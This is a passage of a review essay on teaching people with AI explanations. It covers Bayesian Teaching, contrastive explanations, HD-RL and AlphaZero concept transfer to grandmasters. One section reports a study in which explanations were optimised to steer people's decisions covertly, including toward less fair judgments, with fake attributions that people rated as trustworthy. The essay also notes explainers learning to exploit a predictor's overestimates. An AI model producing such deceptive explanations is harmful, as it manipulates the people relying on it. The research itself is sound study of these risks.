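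Simulated learners that fit these assumptions learned almost as fast from AToM as from a teacher that knew their type from the start. AToM also clearly beat GPT-4, which chose examples from a prompt describing the possible types. Ross and Andreas then ran an experiment in which people had ten minutes to work out what a mystery function did to numbers. Each person first got a hint that was wrong in one of two ways, which created two types of learner. Scores for early, correct guesses were about a third higher with AToM or GPT-4 than with random examples.

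AToM identified the person's type 71% of the time and GPT-4 only 53%, barely better than guessing, yet people learned about equally well from both. GPT-4 tended to start with small numbers, which may be easier for people to work with, while AToM started with large ones because they rule out more wrong functions. AToM's model of the learner makes no distinction between 3 and 30 if both are equally informative. Estimating someone's wrong beliefs accurately may not help much if the model leaves out what they find easy. The type of learner whose hint was wrong about when the function had a value learned faster than with random examples, but the other type, whose hint had a wrong number in the formula, showed no significant improvement.

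### What people expect an AI to answer

So far in this section, people have been learning the right answer. Someone who wants to predict an AI's answers also starts with beliefs about the AI. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) found in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* that people mostly expect an AI to classify an image as they would, which the researchers call *belief projection*.

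Their method, *Bayesian Teaching*, chooses examples that would lead a simulated learner to the AI's answer, whether or not that answer is right. The probability of choosing a set of examples τ is

P(τ | y\*, d) ∝ f(y\* | d, τ),

where d is the image in question, y\* is the AI's answer, and f is the probability that the simulated learner would give this answer after seeing the examples. Each set contains two images from the category the AI chose and two from an alternative. If p is how well the image fits a pair of examples, then

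f = p(d | AI's category) / [p(d | AI's category) + p(d | alternative)].

For instance, the AI labelled one picture of a barn as a flagpole. If the picture fits a pair of flagpole examples five times as well as a pair of barn examples, f is 5/6, or 0.83. Yang and colleagues counted sets with f above 0.8 as helpful. They also applied the same idea to pixels to make heat maps. To do this, they covered random parts of an image and checked which visible parts led the network to its answer.

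In the experiment, 631 people each predicted the AI's choice between two categories for 150 images. The AI was wrong on 100 of them, and nobody got feedback. The next table shows the percentage of the AI's choices that people predicted correctly. The first row is what someone would score if they always knew the true category and expected the AI to choose it.

| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All images |
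|---|---|---|---|
| Complete belief projection | 100 | 0 | 33 |
| People without explanations | 85.3 | 32.5 | 49.8 |
| People with helpful examples and heat maps | 78.9 | 44.0 | 55.0 |

Explanations made people better at predicting the AI's mistakes and slightly worse at predicting its correct answers. Even with explanations, they did worse than chance on the mistakes.

Most of this correction seems to have come from the heat maps. Across conditions, people with heat maps predicted more of the AI's mistakes and fewer of its correct answers. A map can show, for example, that the AI's answer depends on the weathervane and not the barn. Compared with random examples, helpful ones improved predictions when the AI was right but had no clear effect when it was wrong (p = 0.08).

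Examples could also make people's predictions worse, depending on how familiar the categories were. When the AI was right, examples helped people with unfamiliar categories, such as two similar breeds of terrier, and hurt them with familiar ones. When the AI was wrong, the pattern reversed. (These comparisons combine helpful and random examples.) The examples probably taught people to recognise unfamiliar categories, which would help them predict the AI's answer when it was right but mislead them when it was wrong.

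The simulated learner was nearly a copy of the AI, since both used the same neural network to turn images into features. When the AI was right, people predicted its answers better if f was higher. When the AI was wrong, which is when people most needed help, f had no detectable relationship with their predictions. Examples that lead the network to call a barn a flagpole apparently don't lead a person to expect the same mistake.

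This test was also aided, because people saw the examples and heat maps while they made each prediction. The method had chosen the examples using the AI's answer to that same image, so some of the benefit could be leakage of that answer. The experiment doesn't show whether anyone could predict the AI better afterwards.

### Explaining the difference from a likely human choice

Someone who already has an answer in mind may want to know why the AI's answer is better than theirs. To address this, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that predicts what a person would probably choose and explains only how the AI's choice differs. Ordinary explanations, which the paper calls *unilateral*, list everything in favour of the AI's choice.

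In their task, people pick the best of seven exercises for a fictional character. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates. The system predicts that many people would choose resistance training, and explains that this may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility. The unilateral explanation also covers the intensity of pilates and Natalie's preference for indoor group activities.

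The first two of the system's four parts are an AI that recommends an exercise and a model of an average person. Both score an exercise by adding up how well it matches the character's fitness, goals and preferences. The AI's weights come from an exercise expert's rankings, and the human model's weights come from online workers' choices. The predicted human choice, or *foil*, is the exercise the human model scores highest, excluding the one the AI recommends.

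The third part compares the two exercises on each consideration, using the expert's weights. Suppose pilates scores 2 for flexibility and 0.5 for muscle, while resistance training scores 0 and 1. The differences are +2 and −0.5, so the explanation should emphasise flexibility and concede that resistance training is better for muscle. It leaves out any of Natalie's other needs that both exercises match equally well. GPT-4 then turns the differences into sentences and adds facts that connect them to the exercises.

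The analysis included 628 people. Each answered five questions alone, then 14 under one of five conditions, then five more alone. The AI answered about 71% of questions correctly, while people working alone answered about 30% correctly. The table shows the share of correct answers, adjusted for people's scores on the first five questions.

| Condition | With the AI | Afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|
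| No AI | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Unilateral explanation | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Contrast with predicted choice | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Contrast with random choice | no figure stated | 0.41 |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 0.57 | 0.43 |

While the AI was available, the kind of explanation made little difference to accuracy. (Buçinca and colleagues show the figure only in a chart.) On average, people did much better with the AI than without it, but when its advice was wrong, they were right only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working alone. Contrastive explanations did not make people less likely to follow bad advice.

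The difference appeared after the AI was removed. People who had seen contrasts with a predicted choice scored 0.47, against 0.39 for those who had seen unilateral explanations (p = 0.02), a gain of less than half a question out of five. Contrastive explanations significantly improved scores over having no AI, even though people could see the AI's recommendation. Unilateral explanations did not, which fits what Gajos and Mamykina found with meals.

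The comparison with the no-AI group probably makes the AI look more helpful than it was. The researchers excluded people in the AI groups who scored below 20%, but they don't describe a similar rule for people without AI, some of whom would have scored that low. This doesn't affect the comparison between kinds of explanation in the same way.

It is less clear that predicting the person's choice helped. The system assumes that everyone thinks like one average person, and when its prediction is wrong, it answers an objection the person never had. Random contrasts show the effect of poor predictions. People given them still scored 0.41, compared with 0.47 for predicted contrasts, and the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.09). Most of the seven exercises suit most characters to some degree, so even a random alternative was often worth considering. That may not hold in medicine, where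 a random alternative treatment might just waste a doctor's time.

The online workers whose choices trained the human model disagreed a good deal with one another, and Buçinca and colleagues expect a model of each individual to teach better. But people who saw the AI's choice compared with their own actual choice scored 0.43, no better than those who saw it compared with a predicted choice. Those shown their own choice had to answer before reading why their answer was inferior, and they reported feeling less competent. This timing may have cancelled out the benefit of knowing their actual choice.

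## Training explanations on human decisions

The contrastive explanations in the last section relied on a simple model of what an average person would choose. With enough recorded decisions, a neural network can learn to predict people's choices, including how an explanation changes them. An explainer can then train against this predictor much as it would against a student model. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) call their version HD-RL in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*.

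The main task is to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a short post. The researchers collected 2,260 Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT, then had GPT-5.4 summarise each post and write a new one of about the same length from the summary. People see a post with two to six hints, such as "Look for em dashes", and answer "human" or "AI". The hints never include a verdict, because the researchers wanted people to form their own judgement. The hints also don't include any other model's answer, so the experiments measure task accuracy.

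### From recorded decisions to a reward

Shu and colleagues had three leading language models write hints for 2,712 posts, and kept the two most different sets of hints for each post. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers on a public website made 21,263 decisions about whether a post was written by a human or AI, or about four for each pairing of a post with a set of hints. They were right 51.3% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. They answered "human" for 61% of the human-written posts and 59% of the AI-written posts.

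The researchers then trained a predictor on these decisions. Qwen 3.6, an open language model, processes the post and the hints, and its last layer turns them into a list of 5,120 numbers. Five small networks each use this list to estimate the probability that a person will answer "AI", and the predictor averages the five estimates. The researchers trained only the small networks because a whole language model could easily overfit so few decisions.

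A common score for such predictors is log loss, the average of −log of the probability that the predictor gave to the answer people chose, where lower is better. On new posts, the predictor scored 0.57. A version that saw only the post scored 0.67, the same as always predicting a 60% chance of "human". The post alone was therefore almost no use for predicting people's answers, and adding the hints helped a good deal.

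Predicting which of two sets of hints would help more with the same post was harder. The predictor picked the better set 64.1% of the time, counting ties as half right, and 72.4% of the time when people's accuracy with the two sets differed by at least 25 percentage points. Some of its errors must come from noise in the data, because two groups of four people would differ by 27 points on average even if everyone answered by tossing a coin.

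Write x for the post, e for the hints, y for the true author and S for the predictor's probabilities. The predicted chance that a person answers correctly is

q = S(answer = y | x, e).

The explainer, another copy of Qwen 3.6, writes eight sets of hints for each of about 1,100 further posts. Reinforcement learning then adjusts it to increase the average of

log q − β KL(π_E ‖ π_ref) − γ × length.

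The logarithm penalises very misleading hints most heavily. A fall in q from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers log q by 0.12, while a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers it by 0.69. The KL term penalises differences between the explainer's probabilities, π_E, and those of the original model, π_ref, which discourages drift from the original model's way of writing. It also makes training less likely to produce strange wording that works only on the predictor. The length penalty discourages hints that are too long for people to bother reading. With β = 0.04 and γ = 0.001 per token, an extra 50 tokens add 0.05 to the penalty, so they are worthwhile only if they raise q from 0.60 to more than 0.63 (ignoring any change in the KL term).

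The reward depends on the true author, but the explainer's only input is the post. It therefore has to infer who wrote the post as well as which hints will lead people to the right answer.

### The experiment with 1,277 people

Shu and colleagues tested the trained explainer on 678 new posts. The 1,277 participants, in seven groups, made 14,789 decisions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, adjusted for differences between participants and between posts.

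| Hints | All posts | Posts by people | Posts by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 55.0 | 45.4 |
| Untrained model | 51.2 | 59.9 | 42.4 |
| Untrained model, shown helpful and misleading hints | 53.1 | 63.3 | 42.6 |
| Trained on people's preferences | 54.0 | 62.9 | 44.9 |
| Trained on the model's own correctness | 54.7 | 61.1 | 48.2 |
| Trained on a language model's decisions | 55.2 | 61.9 | 48.3 |
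| HD-RL | 63.8 | 66.7 | 60.8 |

HD-RL beat the best alternative by 8.6 points, which is much larger than the statistical uncertainty of less than two points either way for each of the two groups. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the website did not run all seven conditions at the same time and the groups ranged from 38 to 350 people.

Most of HD-RL's advantage came from posts written by AI. The other explainers tended to point out signs of a human author regardless of who wrote the post. In one AI-written post, for example, the writer asks for help with a student project but says they don't want anyone to do it for them. The explainer trained on preferences presented this disclaimer as typical of a real student. HD-RL's explanation listed "carefully balanced disclaimers" as something to look for, a description that fits AI writing better.

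The researchers had GPT-5.4 classify whether each hint suggested a human or an AI author. For AI-written posts, HD-RL's hints suggested an AI author 81.4% of the time, compared with less than 40% for every other explainer. People identified these posts correctly 65.3% of the time when the hint suggested an AI author, but only 37.3% of the time when it suggested a human. Combining these rates with HD-RL's 81.4% gives an expected accuracy of 60.1%, close to the 60.8% that people achieved. HD-RL's gain on these posts may therefore come almost entirely from suggesting the correct author more often. If so, its hints work partly as recommendations, even though they never state a verdict.

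HD-RL achieved only about half of its predicted lead over the hints trained on a language model's decisions. People's predicted accuracy with HD-RL's hints was 71.2%, but they scored 63.7% before adjustment. With the other hints, predicted and actual accuracy were both 55.1%. Such overestimates are a common problem when training against a predictor, because the explainer learns to produce whatever the predictor overrates.

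HD-RL produced a similar gain on a second task, in which people read a short US congressional speech and decided whether the speaker was a Democrat or a Republican. The researchers collected 11,615 decisions to train a new predictor, then tested 480 people on 300 new speeches. Accuracy was 50.7% without hints, 51.2% with hints from an untrained model shown helpful and misleading examples, and 61.7% with HD-RL hints. The experiment did not include explainers trained on preferences or on the model's own correctness.

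### Explanations that people like, and models that know the answer

Language models commonly train on human preferences, so Shu and colleagues tested whether preferences would produce useful hints. They collected 18,891 choices between two sets of hints for the same post and trained a reward model on them. This model gives each set a score s, and the probability that a person prefers the first set is

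P(e₁ preferred to e₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂))).

People preferred hints from an explainer trained on these scores to hints from the original language models in 62.2% of 550 comparisons. But people who used the new hints were right 54.0% of the time, almost ten percentage points less than with HD-RL.

The preference data show why. People couldn't tell who had written a post, so they had little basis for choosing the hints that would have helped them. For some AI-written posts, one set of hints suggested an AI author and the other suggested a human author, and people preferred the correct set 50.8% of the time. They somewhat preferred longer hints, choosing the longer set 58.7% of the time when it was more than 50 words longer.

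Another condition rewarded the model for its own correct answers. The model wrote hints and then gave a verdict, receiving +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. It learned to identify the author 85.6% of the time, but people who read its hints scored only 54.7%. *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (2023) had already reported that a model's success at a task is a poor predictor of whether its written reasons help people with that task.

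People who copied that model's verdicts would be right 85.6% of the time, far more often than people using HD-RL's hints. So showing the verdict would probably work better if the only aim is to make correct decisions about these posts. Hints would have a clearer advantage if people learned from them to judge posts without help.

### Help with a decision is not yet a lesson

The experiments don't show whether people learned this, because participants had the hints for every decision and weren't tested afterwards on new posts without them. Some hints could plausibly carry over to other posts, such as those that teach people to notice neatly balanced sentences, but others point to phrases that occur only in the current post.

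The statistical analysis found no detectable change in people's performance with practice. The best estimate is a gain of about one percentage point over 20 posts. However, this estimate combines all seven groups, and people judged only 12 posts each on average, so it provides little evidence about what HD-RL's hints might teach.

The reward would also have to change, because HD-RL's predictor learned from decisions that people made with the hints in view, so it can't distinguish a hint that helps once from one that helps with later posts. *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* proposes an automatic score that comes closer to doing this. The score estimates how much a model's written reasons for one answer help with other similar questions, and it matched the reasons' usefulness to people better than existing measures did.

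A program can be trained directly on unaided tests. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used recorded human decisions to choose what kind of help people should get, though not how to word it. Participants decided which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person. For each question, the program could give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or help on request.

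The researchers first gave 142 people randomly chosen kinds of help and recorded what happened. They defined the reward for each decision as

r = (1 − λ)p + λd.

Here p is 1 if the person answered the current question correctly, and d is 1 if they later answered an unaided question on the same concept correctly. Setting λ = 0 trains the program to improve people's decisions, and setting λ = 1 trains it to improve their learning. The program could adapt to 64 situations, which differed in factors such as whether the AI was right, what the person already knew, and how inclined they were to think hard (their *need for cognition*).

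In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, programs trained for accuracy consistently improved people's decisions. Programs trained for learning were much less successful, teaching people significantly more than the accuracy-trained programs only in the smaller experiment, and only among people with a low need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the data on learning were too weak and that none of the four kinds of help reliably taught people much. Each person answered 24 questions with some form of help assigned, but then only six unaided questions to test what they had learned. This gave about 850 test answers in total, whereas HD-RL trained on 21,263 decisions.

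### A language model in the person's place

Collecting human decisions takes months, so Shu and colleagues tested whether a language model could supply them instead. They repeated the whole HD-RL procedure with 21,263 decisions from Qwen 3.6 in place of the human ones. Qwen was right 76.4% of the time with the same hints that people had used to reach 51.3%. People scored 55.2% with hints from the explainer trained on Qwen's decisions, compared with 63.8% with hints from the one trained on human decisions.

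This is probably because Qwen can often tell who wrote a post without help, so its answers are weak evidence of which hints would help somebody who can't. The test may have been a little unfair to simulated participants, however, because Qwen was prompted to decide who had written the text but not to answer as an ordinary reader would.

Other evidence suggests that such an instruction wouldn't have helped much. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested over 20 language models on questions from US medical licensing exams, Cambridge English exams and the SAT, an American college admission test. The difficulty of each question was known from real test-takers' results. The models were given the questions with their correct answers and estimated how hard they were. Their rankings had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the real ones, ranging from 0.13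 for medicine to 0.41 for SAT mathematics. More capable models were not reliably better, with GPT-5 at 0.34 and the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. The models' estimates were also closer to one another than to the test results.

Li and colleagues also had the models take the exams while playing a weak, average or strong student. This usually changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 answered 92.4% of the SAT mathematics questions correctly by default and 91.4% as a weak student. Among the third of medical questions that people found hardest, 70% were answered correctly by more than nine in ten models. A model that can answer a question correctly can't easily show where a person would get stuck, and this will probably be even harder with more capable models.

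Averaging a model's difficulty estimates over the different roles raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, but the researchers attribute this to averaging out noise, not to realistic role-play. They didn't give the models examples of real students' mistakes or train them on students' answers, and either might work better. The simulated learners in StudentSim were trained on real records, and they predicted chess players' moves much better than GPT-5.4 did. Yang and colleagues found a smaller difference for mathematics, where their simulated learners correctly predicted 63.8% of students' answer choices, compared with 61.2% for GPT-5.4.

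Language models that stand in for learners can also misjudge what people value in teaching. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) reports that the models overestimate how highly learners rate very detailed feedback with many symbols. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* warns that errors like this can go unnoticed if the same simulated student is used both to train a tutor and to score it.

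### Ranking explanations with stand-ins

A stand-in has an easier task if it only has to identify which of several explanations works best. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested 14 multimodal models (language models that also accept images) on versions of five earlier studies with people. It compared how the models and the people ranked the explanations, not whether their scores matched.

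A stand-in can be badly wrong about scores and still rank explanations correctly. Let μ(e) be people's average score with explanation e, and ε(e) the amount by which the stand-in's score differs from it. The stand-in is certain to put two explanations in the right order if

|ε(e₁) − ε(e₂)| < |μ(e₁) − μ(e₂)|.

Suppose people score 64% with one explanation and 59% with another, while the stand-in scores 90% and 87%. The stand-in overestimates people's scores by 26 and 28 points, but it still ranks the explanations correctly because these errors differ by only two points, less than the five-point gap between people's scores.

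One of the five studies was about teaching. Warren, Byrne and Keane taught people to predict whether somebody was over a blood-alcohol limit, then tested them on new cases. People scored 63.6% after *counterfactual* explanations, which show a change that would have reversed the outcome. They scored 61.4% after *causal* explanations, which name a feature that contributed to the outcome, and 59.0% after examples alone.

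The models had probably already seen the formula for blood alcohol in their training data, so Kenny and colleagues invented a new rule with five features, named only x1 to x5. They gave each model five worked examples followed by 300 test questions in each condition. For 13 of the 14 models, the ranking of the three conditions correlated positively with the human ranking. For eight models the two rankings were identical, which would happen one time in six if the conditions were ranked at random.

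This is encouraging, but the models and the people learned different rules. The models also kept the worked examples in view throughout the test, so they did not have to remember them. The counterfactual explanations included a correct label for each changed case, which raised the number of labelled examples from five to ten. The extra labels could help a model for reasons that have little to do with how people learn from counterfactuals.

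The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.65 with the human rankings across all five studies. The rankings were less reliable when explanations differed little in their effect on people. The models also showed little if any benefit from explanations on a text classification task they could already do well without help, a problem Shu and colleagues also had with Qwen. Kenny and colleagues recommend using stand-ins to complement tests with people, for example by narrowing down the explanations that people then try.

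Ranking a few finished explanations is also safer than training an explainer on a stand-in's scores. The inequality above may well hold for three explanations that nobody designed with the stand-in in mind, but reinforcement learning would train the explainer to produce whatever the stand-in overrates. This seems to have happened even with HD-RL's predictor, which had learned from real people.

### Cognitive models of learners

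*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a simulated student is valid only if its designers specify what it knows and how its knowledge changes. Cognitive models of learning specify both. They start without a skill and acquire it from examples and feedback, so their initial ignorance doesn't have to be simulated.

*Model Human Learners* (MacLellan, 2025) used such a model to predict the results of two experiments on teaching methods. The model learns from a worked example in four ways. It looks for a sequence of operations that would produce the answer, finds where the relevant information is on the screen, learns when a skill applies, and learns which skill to choose when several apply. It then works through the same exercises a student would.

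In one of the experiments, students practised fraction problems. Those who practised one type at a time did better during practice, but those who switched between types did better on the later test. The model correctly predicted both results without any data on how people had performed. A program for screening lessons that predicted only performance during practice would have recommended the method that taught less.

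In the other experiment, students had to work out the rule behind a diagram of boxes and arrows. They made fewer errors when the problems were designed to favour the correct rule. The original researchers thought this design worked because it made the correct rule easier to calculate. The model also made fewer errors on these problems, even though all rules are equally easy for it to calculate, so MacLellan proposes instead that the other problems were harder because they were ambiguous. If the answer is 4, for example, a student might explain it as 7 − 3, 2 + 2 or 2 × 2, and only one of these follows the correct rule.

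*Evaluating Alternative Training Interventions Using Personalized Computational Models of Learning* (2024) uses an automatic search to fit such models to individual people. So far, MacLellan's evidence consists of two experiments whose results were already known. The models also learn from structured exercises, and it isn't obvious how they would process a written explanation or a heat map. They seem better suited to choosing the order and design of examples than to training an explainer like HD-RL.

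### Steering people through altered explanations

In HD-RL, the reward is high when people are likely to give the true answer. If the reward were based on a different answer, the same method would train an explainer to lead people to that answer. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, showed that a simpler version of this method can steer people towards a chosen answer.

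Li and Yin used four tasks: predicting whether somebody earns more than $50,000, predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, detecting bias in short texts, and detecting toxic language in short texts. In each task, people saw an AI's recommendation with an attribution. Li and Yin recorded 15 decisions from each of 272 people and trained a small neural network H for each task to predict what people would decide. The networks were right 65% to 79% of the time.

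They then optimised the attribution itself. If x is the case, m the AI's recommendation (+1 or −1) and t the decision they want the person to make, they look for scores e′ that minimise

loss( H(x, m, e′), t ), subject to sign(Σᵢ e′ᵢ) = m.

The condition requires the sum of the scores to support the recommendation. Suppose the AI recommends "earns more than $50,000", and its real scores are +0.5 for education, +0.2 for working hours and −0.1 for age. Scores of +0.1, −0.3 and +0.3 would also satisfy the condition, but they give quite a different impression of the case. The search starts from random numbers and doesn't use the AI model, so apart from the sign of their sum, the final scores contain no information about how the AI reached its recommendation.

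To test the harmful use, Li and Yin tried to make decisions less fair. In the income task, for example, they steered people towards predicting the higher income for men and the lower one for women. In three of the four tasks, people who saw the altered attributions made significantly less fair decisions than people who saw ordinary ones, though the affected measure of fairness varied by task. In the toxicity task, the effect was only marginally significant.

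For the helpful use, the target combined the AI's recommendation with a person's unaided decision, because the combination is often more accurate than either alone. The altered attributions significantly improved people's accuracy on the income, reoffending and bias tasks. They made no detectable difference on the toxicity task, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

In both experiments, people rated the altered attributions about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as ordinary ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally don't notice the manipulation. The ratings are only indirect evidence of this, because someone may sense that an explanation is odd and still give it an average score. But they suggest that asking people to rate explanations is a poor way to detect this kind of steering. The steering also doesn't need much data. In the reoffending task, 1,200 recorded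 decisions from 80 people were enough to make other people's judgements of defendants measurably less fair.

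## Finding what a superhuman model can teach

HD-RL depends on knowing who really wrote each post, and machine teaching starts from a rule the teacher already knows. When a model outperforms every expert, nobody can supply the rule. Someone has to find out what the model has learned that people don't know before working out how to explain it.

Chess has had such models for decades. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Players can ask such a program for its move in any position, but they can't tell from the move which other positions call for the same idea. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that the program's network contains many concepts that chess players already use. The researchers mainly tested for concepts they could name, which is a poor way to find new ones. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge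 Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They published a journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in 2025.

### A direction that separates two lines of play

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For a given position, the network outputs promising moves and an estimate of who is winning. The search uses these estimates to explore moves and replies, and ends with one top-rated line of play and many lower-rated ones. Schut and colleagues assume that AlphaZero often chooses a line because it brings about something useful, such as more active pieces, or avoids something harmful. They look for this useful or harmful feature in the network's activations, the numbers each layer computes for a position.

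They represent a concept as a list of weights v, with one weight for each activation in the layer. If z is the list of activations for a position, vᵀz measures how strongly the concept is present. To find v, they solve

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to vᵀzₜ⁺ ≥ vᵀzₜ⁻ for all t ≤ T,

where zₜ⁺ holds the activations after t moves of the chosen line and zₜ⁻ those after t moves of a rejected line. The concept must therefore be at least as strong in the chosen line at every step. For something AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is the other way round. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' sizes, ignoring their signs, and keeping it small pushes most weights to exactly zero. In practice the inequality needs a margin, because a list of zeros would otherwise satisfy it.

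Suppose a layer has only three activations and the margin is 1. After one move, the activations in the chosen line exceed those in the rejected line by (2, 1, −1), and after two moves by (2, −1, 1). Only the first activation is higher in the chosen line both times. The smallest v that meets the margin both times is (0.5, 0, 0), which gives the other two activations no weight.

Schut and colleagues used layers with 16,384 activations each, far more than there are moves in a line, so some v will nearly always fit, even if AlphaZero's choice reflected no general idea. To reduce this problem, they left out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally. They also compared the chosen line with rejected lines that branch off at later moves, which adds inequalities for v to satisfy. Most of the candidates were still useless, so the method depends heavily on later filters.

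### Where to look and what to show

To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers took two versions of it whose chess ratings differed by 75 Elo points, so the stronger version would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker one. They searched for concepts in positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions disagreed about the best move.

Schut and colleagues chose layers by comparing AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. In layer 19, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In layer 23, which helps to choose the move, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. They take the extra directions as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games don't. But the network learned from AlphaZero's games, so it may simply represent those games in finer detail.

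Results from a different chess network give some support to looking in the late layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in its deeper ones. The deeper layers match human concepts less well, but that doesn't mean a person could learn what they contain.

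To illustrate a concept they had found, Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's search on further positions and kept those in which the concept's vector v separated the chosen line from a rejected one at every step. They used these *prototypes* to teach both the machine students and the grandmasters.

### Teaching an earlier AlphaZero

Earlier sections used student models to compare explanations of something already chosen. This section uses them to decide which concepts are worth explaining. If a concept is a real unit of knowledge, a student that studies some of its prototypes should do better on others it hasn't seen.

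The student has to understand chess without knowing the concept, so Schut and colleagues used a copy of AlphaZero saved partway through training as the student. They measured how often the student (π_S) and the fully trained AlphaZero (π_T) preferred the same move, which is simulation accuracy with moves in place of labels.

For each concept, they picked the latest saved copy that agreed with AlphaZero on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They then split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set, and trained the student to minimise

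Σ_{x ∈ training set} KL( π_T(x) ‖ π_S(x) ),

which moves its probabilities for all the possible moves towards AlphaZero's. Finally, they measured how often the two agreed on the test set.

A weak player can learn something from almost any of AlphaZero's moves, so improvement alone would be little evidence that a student had learned the concept. The researchers therefore trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, also labelled with AlphaZero's play. The student trained on the concept's prototypes improved considerably more on new prototypes. After 50 passes through a small training set of prototypes, it played the new ones as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 further rounds of self-play training.

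The student that studied prototypes also improved more on random positions, so the prototypes seem to be better training material in general, perhaps because they come from positions that even a fairly strong AlphaZero gets wrong. Some of the student's progress on a concept may come from this general improvement rather than from learning the concept itself.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to the rule for choosing a student, so many candidates may have failed because every saved copy had already learned too much of them to serve as the student. If so, the stage tests how late AlphaZero learned a concept as well as whether a student can learn it.

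This student also differs greatly from a person. It has AlphaZero's architecture and has already been through part of the same training, so it probably represents positions in a similar way. It also sees AlphaZero's probability for every move. If this student can't learn a concept from examples, a grandmaster is unlikely to, but a concept the student learns easily could still mean nothing to a person.

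### Removing what human games already contain

The second filter asks whether a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones. The researchers used a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to find the main directions in which the activations vary for each set of games. They then tried to rebuild v from the first k directions of each set. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

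min_β ‖ v − Σᵢ βᵢ uᵢʰ ‖² − min_γ ‖ v − Σᵢ γᵢ uᵢᵃ ‖²,

where uᵢʰ are the directions from human games, uᵢᵃ those from AlphaZero's, and both sums run from 1 to k. A positive score means that AlphaZero's directions rebuild the concept more accurately. They kept a concept only if the score was positive for every k they tried.

This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had survived the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

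The score is objective, but it measures novelty only indirectly. It relies on the games people have played, as AlphaZero's network represents them, so it may miss ideas that grandmasters know but rarely get to use. Schut and colleagues also note that almost any new chess idea will be related to familiar ones, such as giving up a piece for a long-term advantage. AlphaZero may apply a familiar idea in a new kind of position.

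### Four grandmasters

All four participants had held a world championship title of some kind. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, they tried to find the best continuation in four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts without AlphaZero's help. The researchers fixed the study time because the players had little time to spare.

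An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the score measures simulation accuracy. Because AlphaZero is so strong, this should mostly agree with task accuracy, except in positions with several good moves.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

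Every player improved, though the fourth hardly did. The players' comments suggest that the ideas surprised them. They called AlphaZero's moves "clever", "something new" and "not natural", and one described an idea as "hard to spot" even after seeing the solution. The comments show that the players found the material interesting, but people often rate teaching highly without learning much from it.

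Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Any set of whole-number changes that fits this pattern and averages 0.85 has a standard error of at least 0.3 across the concepts. In the most favourable case, chance would produce an average this far from zero about one time in fifty. This is still decent evidence of improvement, but much weaker than the reported figures imply.

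The cause of the improvement is harder to establish because the grandmasters, unlike the machine students, had no control group. Nobody solved both sets of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's lines in between, and nobody studied random positions from its games instead. The players may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who already search for unusual ideas routinely. This doesn't entirely reassure me, since the grandmasters missed three quarters of the puzzles at first, often presumably because they trusted a natural-looking move.

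The researchers could have added a control without recruiting more world champions, who are hard to find. Each player studied different concepts, so the researchers could also have tested each player on another's concepts. If a player improved just as much on concepts they had never studied, the examples would have taught a general lesson about AlphaZero's style.

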